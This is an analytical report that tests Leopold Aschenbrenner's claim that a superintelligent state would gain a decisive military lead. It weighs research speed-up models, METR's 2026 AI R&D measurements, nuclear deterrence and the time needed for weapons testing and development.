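# The claim that superintelligence would open a military gap like modern versus nineteenth-century forces

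## The 2024 argument and the steps it depends on

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers on AI and national security argue that the first state to build it would gain a military advantage so large that no rival could resist, even one with nuclear weapons. The best-known statement of this view is Situational Awareness, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicts that armed forces without superintelligence would become "hopelessly outclassed" within years.

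Aschenbrenner graduated first in his class from Columbia University at 19 and worked at the crypto exchange FTX before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak of sensitive information, according to *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？* (Cassidy, 2026), a New Yorker column in Chinese translation. After the essay he started a hedge fund of the same name to bet on his forecasts. Falling chip stocks and heavy borrowing cut the fund from $45 billion to around $10 billion in July 2026 (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). In 2024 he expected superintelligence by about 2030, but in a letter he sent to investors on 24 November 2026, after the losses, he forecast it for 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*).

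Aschenbrenner's record as a forecaster is good in places. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, who credits him with foreseeing AI spending on the scale of the US defence budget and models that outperform PhDs at intellectual tasks. The successes Witt lists are in AI, espionage and markets. Aschenbrenner's military forecasts are about what happens after superintelligence exists, so they haven't been tested yet.

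Aschenbrenner makes the military argument in two chapters. The earlier one, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, begins with AI research because that job happens entirely on computers. He estimates how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could run. At 2024 prices, tens of millions of AI chips would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals about 200 million people working day and night, or 100 million if developers keep half the chips for experiments. A leading lab in 2024 had a few hundred researchers. Because experiments also need chips, he estimates that a million times the research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, producing a decade of progress in AI algorithms within a year. He thinks that by the end of the decade, larger fleets of chips would run billions of automated scientists, each smarter than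 any human scientist.

In the later chapter, Aschenbrenner has those scientists work on weapons. He asks the reader to imagine the military history of the twentieth century compressed into less than ten years. Horses and trenches give way to tank armies in a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles follow a couple of years later, and stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. He assumes at least ten years of ordinary technical progress in each calendar year, which this report calls an acceleration factor of at least ten.

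### The six steps

Aschenbrenner doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs all of the following, roughly in this order.

1. Research accelerates. AI systems take over AI research, reach superintelligence within about a year, and go on to do the thinking in other sciences.
2. Weapons research accelerates with it, so that the leading state makes decades of military progress in a few years.
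3. Designs become forces in quantity. Somebody has to build the new weapons, deliver them to units and train the units, which together make up fielding. Aschenbrenner relies here on an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, until the leader has millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
4. The technology gap, measured in years of ordinary progress, decides a conventional war.
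5. The gap also defeats nuclear deterrents. He thinks it "seems likely" that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.
6. The lead lasts long enough. The lead is the calendar time by which one state reaches a level of AI before its rival. During it the rival must neither catch up nor stop the leader.

A reader can find each step plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because it requires all six steps to hold. If each step has an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it hold, the conclusion has a chance of about 26%. At 90% per step, it has about 53%. These figures are only an illustration, and someone who accepts the argument only through step 4 still believes in a very large military advantage.

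Aschenbrenner has doubts about step 6. His claim applies to whoever leads, and he spends much of Situational Awareness warning that the United States could squander its lead. He expects China to be able to build enough computing power, and to steal the key algorithms unless American labs greatly improve their security.

All six steps also assume that the operators can keep a superintelligence under control. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) point out this assumption in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, where they call the whole position the "dominance doctrine". Aschenbrenner treats control as a hard and unsolved problem. He suggests that a state might have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves AI) to make its systems safe, which would shorten its lead by the same amount.

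### A lead of years and a lead of months

The essay makes two versions of the claim, one stronger than the other. In the main version, a lead of one to three years gives an advantage as decisive as the one the US-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. If progress is ten times faster, a lead of two or three years is equivalent to twenty or thirty years at the normal pace.

In the stronger version of the argument, a lead of "mere months" could be enough. Aschenbrenner calls this plausible if the intelligence explosion is rapid, because a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He writes that the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves, even before they were broadly deployed. His examples are hacking that shuts down a rival's forces, limited drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader with death, and engineered pathogens.

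The months version leaves no time to build robot factories, so it skips most of step 3 and depends almost entirely on software and on weapons that work in small numbers. Figures on how fast industry can expand are therefore a serious problem for the main version but almost irrelevant to the months version. If hackers could not disable a well-isolated military network, that would weaken the months version more than the main one.

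### His hedges

In the military chapter, Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how far various frictions would slow things down. He answers that a decisive advantage requires no "godlike advances" and that a billion superintelligent scientists could do a lot. This is a fair answer to the worry about limits but a weaker one to the worry about frictions, because even a modest improvement in a missile has to go through testing, production and training.

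In the chapter on AI research, he calls the error bars "extremely large" and an overnight intelligence explosion implausible. He allows that the last tenth of an AI researcher's job might be hard to automate, which could add a couple of years. Developing robots might add a few more, since engineers have to solve the learning problem, test machines in the physical world, and build the first generation before robots can build their own factories. Regulation and public resistance could also slow the factories, though he expects military competition to remove some of those barriers.

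He treats all this as minor, and it is minor to the question of whether the 2030s will be strange. It matters more to a lead of one to three years, because a delay of a few years in robotics would last as long as the entire lead. A rival that reached superintelligence during the delay would begin its own acceleration before the leader's factories had produced much.

His more recent account keeps the same order of events. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a summary of the November letter for Tencent's technology desk, reports that he divides the speed-up into two stages. The algorithmic stage has begun, and he puts algorithmic progress at two to three times its former pace. In support, the summary cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR, based on Anthropic's internal data, that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. AI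 assistance accounted for about 80% of that speed-up, according to the same estimate. Step 1 therefore has measurements behind it. He expects the physical stage, with AI-designed chips and robots on building sites, only from 2028, so step 3 is still a forecast.

### Three comparisons of very different size

Aschenbrenner illustrates the advantage with three historical contrasts, which describe different gaps. The first is the Gulf War, where he estimates the lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. The second covers Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each, and the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. He credits strategic and diplomatic cunning as well as technology in these cases, and the two sides had developed so separately that a gap in years means little. In the third, which gives this report its title, he compares a military with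 superintelligence facing the arsenals of states without it to "21st century militaries fighting a 19th century brigade of horses and bayonets".

That last gap is at least a century. Even at the pace Situational Awareness predicts, a century of progress would take most of a decade, several times the lead the paper treats as sufficient. The brigade comparison is best read as describing the outcome if the leader stays ahead through the 2030s, and the Gulf War comparison as the paper's actual claim about a lead of two or three years. None of the defeated sides in these comparisons had nuclear weapons, so the comparisons support step 4 at most.

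### What it takes to defeat a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear deterrence requires that an attacker expect unbearable damage in return; the weaker state does not need to be able to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of a war between the United States and China. The United States might eventually win, but it is unwilling to risk losing even one major city.

The threat works only if the weapons can survive a first strike. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, and nuclear powers spend heavily to keep it. They hide missiles in submarines, drive launchers around on trucks, and keep more than one kind of delivery system so that a single breakthrough cannot expose all their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to give priority to "highly survivable systems", reasoning that neither side gains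 by striking first if it cannot destroy the other's forces.

To escape retaliation, an attacker needs a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. There are three ways to do this. The attacker can destroy the weapons where they are, which requires finding all of them. It can disable nuclear command and control (the people, warning sensors and communications used to decide on and order a launch) so that intact weapons never receive an order. Or it can intercept the missiles after launch.

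Aschenbrenner proposes that better sensors would locate "even the quietest current nuclear submarines" and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into the rival's territory, sabotage its weapons and kill its leadership. Robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. He also gives the remote deactivation of all nuclear weapons as an example of a wholly new kind of technology, but doesn't suggest how it would work.

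An attacker can combine these methods, so that interceptors need to deal only with whatever the first strike missed. The standard of success is still far higher than in conventional war. The coalition in 1991 won overwhelmingly despite losing 31 tanks, but an attacker whose disarming strike misses a handful of warheads may lose several cities. The attacker must also believe that the strike will work, without ever having tried it on a real opponent.

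### Speed and feasibility

All six steps depend on two kinds of assumption, which the essay seldom separates. A speed assumption is that something possible will happen fast enough to matter before rivals respond. A feasibility assumption is that physics permits a device or method to work at the required performance.

A simple way to tell doubts about speed from doubts about feasibility is to imagine that the rival stands still for a hundred years. If the leader would then certainly succeed, only speed is in doubt. This is true of building ten million drones of an existing type, since everyone knows such drones can be made. If the leader might still fail, feasibility is in doubt. For example, a sensor meant to track a quiet submarine across a whole ocean might never work, because the signal that reaches it may be too weak to pick out from the noise, and no amount of intelligence could then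 recover it.

More and better researchers shorten the path to a device that physics allows, and they may find a method that humans overlooked, but they cannot make a method work if physics rules it out. An argument from the number of automated scientists is therefore strongest where the only obstacle is the time human researchers would need. Aschenbrenner himself concedes both the limits of science, which more researchers cannot remove, and frictions, which take time to overcome.

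### Later restatements

The claim has since moved from one former employee's essay into the wider strategic literature, and the later versions are mostly more careful.

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence and accept the claim only for the sake of argument. They identify two conditions it depends on. First, the leap in military capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous, because other states could match a gradual one with their own projects. Second, superintelligence must be able to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones, which depends on what physics allows as well as on speed.

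In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish between steps 4 and 5. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance through a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure or through next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well. The capabilities they list for this are sensors that make the ocean transparent, a way to pinpoint mobile launchers, and a missile defence that prevents retaliation. They repeat the comparison with the conquistadors, but say only that a sole possessor of superintelligence "might" be that overwhelming. They also doubt that rivals would wait passively, and they base their strategy on the threat of sabotage.

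In *AI and International Security*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the boats' service. They write that no existing institution is ready for "a century of military science occurring every decade". They use the same acceleration factor as Aschenbrenner, but as a supposition. The example also leaves open whether even a century of progress would be enough to find a submarine.

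Pruet and colleagues report that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They contrast a world in which AI capabilities improve gradually as resources grow with one in which they jump, and they associate only the second with the idea that a small lead could be decisive. Several of the officials they interviewed worried more about step 3. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the armed forces assimilate it.

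RAND, the American policy research institute, recommends a strategy of "Freedom of Action" in its 2026 paper on securing US advantage on the way to superintelligence, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. The United States would spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

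## How far automated research could speed up weapons science

If the leading state makes *a* years of ordinary progress in each calendar year and its rival makes *b*, a lead of *L* calendar years opens a technology gap of (*a* − *b*) × *L* years. The table shows this gap when the rival continues at the ordinary pace (*b* = 1).

| Leader's acceleration factor | 1-year lead | 2-year lead | 3-year lead |
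|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 30 | 29 | 58 | 87 |
| 100 | 99 | 198 | 297 |

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) uses the US-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years, as his standard for a decisive military advantage. He assumes that superintelligence would make research ten times faster. If the rival keeps advancing at the normal pace, the leader gains nine years on it each year. A three-year lead would then open a gap of 27 years, which meets the standard. A two-year lead would fall slightly short at 18 years, and a one-year lead well short at nine. With a one-year lead, research would have to be 21 times faster to open a gap of even 20 years.

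If automation makes weapons research ten times faster, the leader needs a head start of about 11 years to open a gap of a century, the minimum for the comparison with horses and bayonets. With a one-year lead, research would have to be about 100 times faster, and with a three-year lead, about 34 times. So the nineteenth-century comparison doesn't follow from Aschenbrenner's numbers unless the rival goes without superintelligence for more than a decade.

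The formula gives even less support to the claim that a lead of months could be decisive, because six months of research at ten times the normal speed would open a gap of four and a half years.

The gap also depends on the rival's own pace. If the rival can buy or steal AI good enough to triple its rate of progress, a three-year lead is worth 21 years of progress instead of 27. Once the rival has its own superintelligence, it advances at the same tenfold speed as the leader, so the gap stops growing but doesn't close by itself. The rival stays a little under three calendar years behind.

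All this assumes the factor of ten. Whether automated research could produce it in weapons science is a separate and harder question.

### From research effort to progress

Economists often describe research with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which technology improves because people work on it, but each further improvement takes more work than the last. The formula is

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

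where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the output. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

The usual figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, draws on them. Between 1930 and 2020, the world's effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, 4% annual growth in the number of researchers produces 1.25% annual technological growth.

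Making progress ten times faster overnight would require 21.5 times as many researchers, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is ten. Keeping it ten times faster would then require the number of researchers to grow by 40% a year, since ideas would be getting harder to find ten times as quickly. The workforce would be about 60 times its original size after three years, the longest lead Aschenbrenner discusses, and about 620 times after ten years.

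These numbers are small compared with the increase in effort Aschenbrenner expects. By the formula, his millionfold increase in AI research effort would speed up progress about 30,000 times, but he claims only a tenfold speedup. That very large reduction allows for everything research needs besides researchers, and the dispute is about whether the same reduction is large enough for weapons.

Besides thinking, research mainly needs experiments. The two are complements, so more of one helps less and less without more of the other. If a tenth of a research programme's calendar time goes on physical work that no amount of thinking can shorten, the programme can never go more than ten times faster, even if the thinking takes no time at all. Speeding up weapons research tenfold therefore requires that at least 90% of its calendar time be compressible. The next section covers how much time testing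 and certification take.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a pessimistic version of the model in a footnote, which credits the point to the economist Phil Trammell. As the number of AI researchers grows, they run out of work they can do in parallel, until there is almost nothing useful left to do but wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, or about thirteenfold. If effort climbs steadily to that level over a decade, growth reaches that rate only at the end, and the average speed-up is about sevenfold. This version also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Under these assumptions, according to the footnote, the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear".

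### Replies made for AI research

Situational Awareness answers the main objections to a rapid speed-up at some length, but nearly all its answers are about AI research, and some are good answers only for that field.

Aschenbrenner regards limited computing power as the most important bottleneck, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models. But he argues that automated researchers would use the same chips at least ten times more effectively. They could try ideas on small models and extrapolate, as human researchers already do. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. Automated researchers would also avoid bugs and pick better experiments. Colleagues at AI labs told him that getting experiments right the first time would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

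Choosing experiments well would help in any science, so that advantage would carry over at least partly to materials or propulsion. AI research has another advantage that doesn't carry over. Aschenbrenner points out that each tenfold gain in training efficiency gives researchers ten times as much effective computing power for their next experiments, which loosens the bottleneck on further research. A better rocket propellant doesn't similarly increase the number of test stands available to its inventors.

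Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with what he considers the best counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet the few labs with large computers make most of the progress at the frontier, which suggests that researchers without equipment achieve little. Aschenbrenner answers that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know what the labs know. His reply is reasonable for academics, but the objection would be stronger in a field such as submarine detection, where research requires ships and tests at sea.

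Economists point out that if machines take over 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon limits how fast the work can go. Aschenbrenner accepts this for the economy as a whole and explicitly exempts only AI research, where he says AI could eventually do 100% of the job because researchers work entirely on computers. He contrasts this with biology, which might need a lot of laboratory work. A scientist who develops heat-resistant alloys or infrared sensors also has to make samples and measure them. Until robots can do that, weapons science is limited in the way he describes for biology.

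The evidence on diminishing returns is mixed. Aschenbrenner argues that it would be an odd coincidence if a millionfold increase in effort were just enough to keep progress at its old rate, an argument that applies to any field that gets such an increase. He then argues that returns in AI are good enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. By his rough estimate, AI algorithms became a hundred times more efficient in four years while research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. Returns look much worse in Bloom's figures for the whole economy, where research effort has to grow about ninefold to keep the same pace each time the level of technology doubles. The two measures have different units, so they can't be compared exactly, but the AI figure gives no reason to expect equally good returns in jet engines.

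He also argues that algorithms have plenty of room to improve, because human brains learn from far less data than AI models. The brain is proof that more efficient learning is possible, but no similar example exists in nature for most of the devices weapons designers want.

When the essay turns to science in general, it relies on the number and intelligence of the automated scientists and on robot technicians that work at at least ten times human speed. It doesn't reconsider the bottlenecks as they apply to laboratories. The argument of step 2 is weakest where it moves from AI research to weapons research.

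### What the evidence of late 2026 covers

AI research is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that its pace at Anthropic has nearly doubled. METR had unusually deep access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR's estimate fits Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that AI would speed up the work of AI labs by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027.

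Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers must be working to produce that result. Part of the growth in capabilities comes from companies using more computing power for training, so algorithmic research must be two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in research, so labour must be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten. Staff at Anthropic informally report a factor of twelve.

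Her estimate is very uncertain, as she says, but it is useful for weapons science. She estimates that making researchers ten times faster has made their research two or three times faster, in a field where most experiments run inside a computer. Fields with slower and more expensive experiments should gain less from the same increase in labour, if the same pattern holds there. But a tenfold increase in labour is small compared with what Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence.

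METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

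AI models do worse on work without checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when graders judge work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

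The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the criticism with data from real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration, because the company hadn't released comparable data. AI could double a lab's pace while failing at many long, messy tasks, as long as people can give it the tasks it does well.

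A laboratory with few test stands would most value the ability to choose experiments well. Aschenbrenner expects AI to surpass people at this, because developers could train models to predict the outcomes of millions of AI experiments. Those experiments run on a computer and give clean results quickly. Training a model the same way on explosives or turbine blades would require building and destroying a great many of them, or a simulator accurate enough to replace physical tests.

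Naam notes that the AI Futures Project forecasts a singularity (runaway growth in AI's abilities) fairly soon, both in its scenario AI 2027 and in recent updates. Such projections often rely on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but a forecast about automating sensor engineers' work would need different evidence.

In mathematics and coding, a computer can check solutions automatically. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, has driven gains in both fields but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

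AI's gains in mathematics don't show how fast it could advance research that depends on physical experiments. Mathematicians need no apparatus, and a computer can check their proofs. Some military problems are similar, such as codebreaking, route planning, and much of the software that separates a faint signal from noise. But researchers can only confirm a theory about an alloy or a propellant by taking measurements.

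AI has also had measured successes in natural science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that experimental methods, at their current rate, would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and the paper notes that experiments still reveal details AlphaFold's predictions miss. A weapons programme could repeat this success in fields where it has a comparable archive of measurements. Militaries have large archives in some fields, but no such archive would exist for a truly new class of weapon.

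### A century in a decade

A Forethought paper makes the most detailed case that the speed-up would spread beyond AI. Its conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing just as AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, and that AI doesn't accelerate its own development. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over a decade. Using its growth formula, the paper converts this into more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress, three times the 100 years that a tenfold speed-up would produce in a decade.

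Forethought acknowledges that the formula ignores laboratories, but argues that AI scientists could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of researcher-years designing a single important experiment. People directed by AI, and later robots, could run more experiments in parallel. To be cautious, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies the required research effort by ten and still finds that far more than that would be available. It concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

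The weak point is the factor of ten. A fixed multiplier assumes that experiments slow research by a constant factor, which enough thinking can always overcome. In the logarithmic version, the shortage of experiments gets worse as thinking becomes more plentiful, and another tenfold increase in effort adds very little. The evidence from AI research can't yet distinguish the two, since a twofold speed-up is compatible with both.

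A ten-year average also overstates the gap that a short lead would produce. If the lead begins when AI effort equals human effort, and AI effort grows fivefold a year, the standard formula gives the leader about two years of ordinary progress by the end of the first year, eight by the end of the second and 22 by the end of the third. Subtracting the rival's progress leaves gaps of roughly one, six and 19 years, compared with nine, 18 and 27 in the table. The logarithmic version gives a gap of about six years after three years. In Forethought's aggressive scenario, where effort grows 25-fold a year, the standard formula gives about 31 years of progress by the end of the second year. The gap would also be larger if the lead began later, once AI effort was already far above the human level. The formula therefore allows a Gulf War gap within Aschenbrenner's lead but doesn't guarantee one.

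Forethought's first defence also works less well for weapons. The paper argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so medicine and particle physics could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology made up the difference. This is fine for an economy, but a weapon needs all its critical parts, so the hardest field determines when it is ready. A century of progress in guidance software doesn't produce an interceptor if the rocket motor is too slow to reach the target. The leader's one way around this is to choose weapons whose critical parts are mostly software, such as autonomous drones of an existing type. Some of Aschenbrenner's examples are therefore much better supported than others.

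Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research institute Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work broadly, and that automated research on its own will drive less growth. Research accounts for only part of past growth, and it depends on equipment and on many kinds of work outside the laboratory. Forethought could accept much of this, since it also expects robots to take over physical labour. The disagreement is about whether faster research or broad automation comes first, which matters a lot for military purposes. If weapons research can't go much faster until AI has automated machine shops and test ranges, step 2 of the argument has to wait for part of step 3, and the lead shrinks in the meantime.

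AI researchers have been unsure about the timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them how likely technological progress was to become dramatically faster once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. Those answers predate the results of 2026, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of metallurgy. Still, the lead in question is about two years, and the median respondent thought such a speed-up unlikely in that time.

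The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI will speed up science at all. Pruet and colleagues contrast two views. Microsoft's chief executive has announced a goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. The warning is plausible for basic science but weaker for much of weapons development. An engineer who wants a lighter airframe can use an accurate prediction without knowing why it is accurate, at least while the design stays close to those in the data. The warning is stronger for the "completely new paradigms" that Aschenbrenner expects, because a model trained on existing weapons has the least relevant data for them.

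## How testing and development time limit the speed-up

A major American weapon takes just over 12 years, on average, to go from the formal start of its programme to a first version that troops can use. This figure comes from *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. In 2019 the average was ten years, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The latest figure combines results with forecasts. The 43 programmes that have delivered took 11 years on average, and the 17 that haven't are expected to take more than 12. The figure also leaves out six programmes, most of them long delayed, that have not yet set a new delivery date.

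Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration would cut 12 years to about 14 months. Whether that is possible depends on how much of the 12 years is spent thinking, which AI could speed up enormously, and how much is spent building things and waiting to see how they perform.

### From requirement to first delivery

The table follows an imaginary new missile interceptor through its development.

| Stage | What happens | Kind of work |
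|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Officers and officials decide what the interceptor must hit, at what range and for what price | Thinking and bargaining |
| Design | Engineers choose the motor, sensors and airframe | Thinking, with some laboratory measurements |
| Component tests | Technicians fire motors on stands and shake, heat and freeze the electronics | Physical |
| Prototype | Suppliers make the parts and a workshop assembles the first missiles | Physical |
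| Integrated tests | Crews launch complete missiles at targets | Physical |
| Redesign | Engineers work out why a test failed, change the design and test again | Thinking, then physical |
| Certification | Independent testers try the weapon with ordinary crews, and officials approve it | Physical, then thinking |
| First delivery | A unit receives the missiles and learns to use them | Physical |

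Testing and redesign are the hardest part of a programme to schedule, because nobody knows in advance how many rounds will be needed. Programme offices blame their delays on immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other things. GAO also blames a linear process in which the Pentagon fixes requirements, cost and schedule before design begins and then spends years building to them. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a ground control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

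People often blame testing for delays that began earlier. According to GAO, programmes start with optimistic assumptions, which tests then expose. Automated research could reduce these delays, since better designs would fail fewer tests and need fewer rounds of redesign and retesting.

Development also tends to take longer when the technology is new. The F-15EX fighter, an update of a 1970s design, entered a fast-track procurement route with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that took fast-track routes between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, and GAO found that many of these struggled to deliver anything usable in time. The leader in Aschenbrenner's argument wants weapons much newer than an updated F-15, so more of its development would be slow.

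### The arithmetic of the physical share

Suppose a 12-year programme consists of eight years of thinking followed by four years of physical work. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the programme takes 8 ÷ *s* + 4 years. If *s* is 100, the thinking takes about a month and the whole programme takes 4.1 years, making it 2.9 times as fast as before. Even if the thinking took no time, the programme would be only three times as fast, because the physical work would still take four years.

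The result depends mostly on the physical share:

| Physical work in a 12-year programme | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 4 years | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 6 years | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 years | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Even if thinking becomes 100 times faster, the programme can speed up tenfold only if it includes no more than about 13 months of physical work. Some of the "thinking" in a real programme is meetings, budget rounds and approvals. If these take up two of the eight years of thinking and continue at human speed, the programme in the example takes 6.1 years and the speed-up falls to 2.0.

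Physical work can also go faster. Suppose that half of the four physical years goes on tests that could run in parallel, and the other half on a chain of prototypes, each dependent on the results of the last. With four times as many test stands, the tests take six months and the whole programme takes 2.6 years. If simulation then replaces half of the prototype chain, the programme takes 1.6 years. If half of the remaining chain is construction, and robots build ten times as fast as people, the total falls to 1.1 years, a speed-up of 10.6. A tenfold speed-up is therefore arithmetically possible, but it requires fast robots, accurate simulators and a large stock of test equipment as well as superintelligence. The leader would have to use part of its lead to acquire them.

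Some tests need a lot of equipment but not necessarily much time. To be 95% confident that a missile works at least 90% of the time, testers need 29 successful launches in a row. For 99% reliability, they need 299. With enough missiles and ranges, they could do all 299 in a week. If a failure forces a redesign, they need more launches, because those of the old version no longer count in full as evidence that the new one is reliable.

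If the leader's advantage lasts one to three years, a weapon that takes 4.1 years to develop will arrive after the advantage has ended, even if work starts on the first day. The average pace of research doesn't capture this problem. In Aschenbrenner's compressed twentieth century, a new generation of weapons appears every couple of years, which would require each programme to go about six times as fast as now. The leader can run many programmes at once, but that doesn't shorten any of them.

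Superintelligence could let a military skip generations of weapons. Automated scientists might work out on paper what would otherwise have taken three successive aircraft to learn, and build only the last. The first new weapon would then be decades ahead of existing ones, even if it took four years to develop. But skipping a generation also means losing the measurements it would have provided, so the final design would rest on more untested assumptions and be more likely to fail its first tests. Some of those failures might show that the device can't reach the required performance at all, in which case the mistake was assuming that the weapon was feasible, not just that it could be built quickly.

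### Crash programmes and wartime drones

States have developed important weapons in much less than 12 years without any AI. The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project, which became known as the Manhattan Project, in the summer of 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945. The US Navy committed to Polaris, a solid-fuelled missile for submarines, in December 1956, and the first submarine to carry it went on patrol in November 1960.

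These cases show that ordinary programmes take years longer than physics requires, which helps Aschenbrenner's argument. Both projects saved time by spending more money and accepting lower standards. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once, along with reactors to make plutonium, and began building factories before scientists had finished the research. The Navy cut an unfinished attack submarine in two and inserted a section for missiles. It also accepted a first version of Polaris with a shorter range than it had wanted.

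Unexpected physical problems and production rates still sometimes limited how fast the work could go. The first large plutonium reactor shut down soon after it started because xenon, a by-product of fission, absorbed the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The engineers could fix this only because they had built in spare fuel channels. In the last months before the first bombs were ready, the schedule depended heavily on how fast the plants could produce uranium and plutonium. Looking only at famous successes also overstates how well such projects usually go. For example, the United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew.

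A rival can run crash programmes too. Suppose a mobilised rival needs four years to develop a weapon, and half of that time goes to physical work such as building and testing. If AI made the design and analysis 100 times faster, the leader would finish in about two years. AI adds only a factor of two in this example, and most of the improvement on the peacetime average comes from urgency, which is available to both sides.

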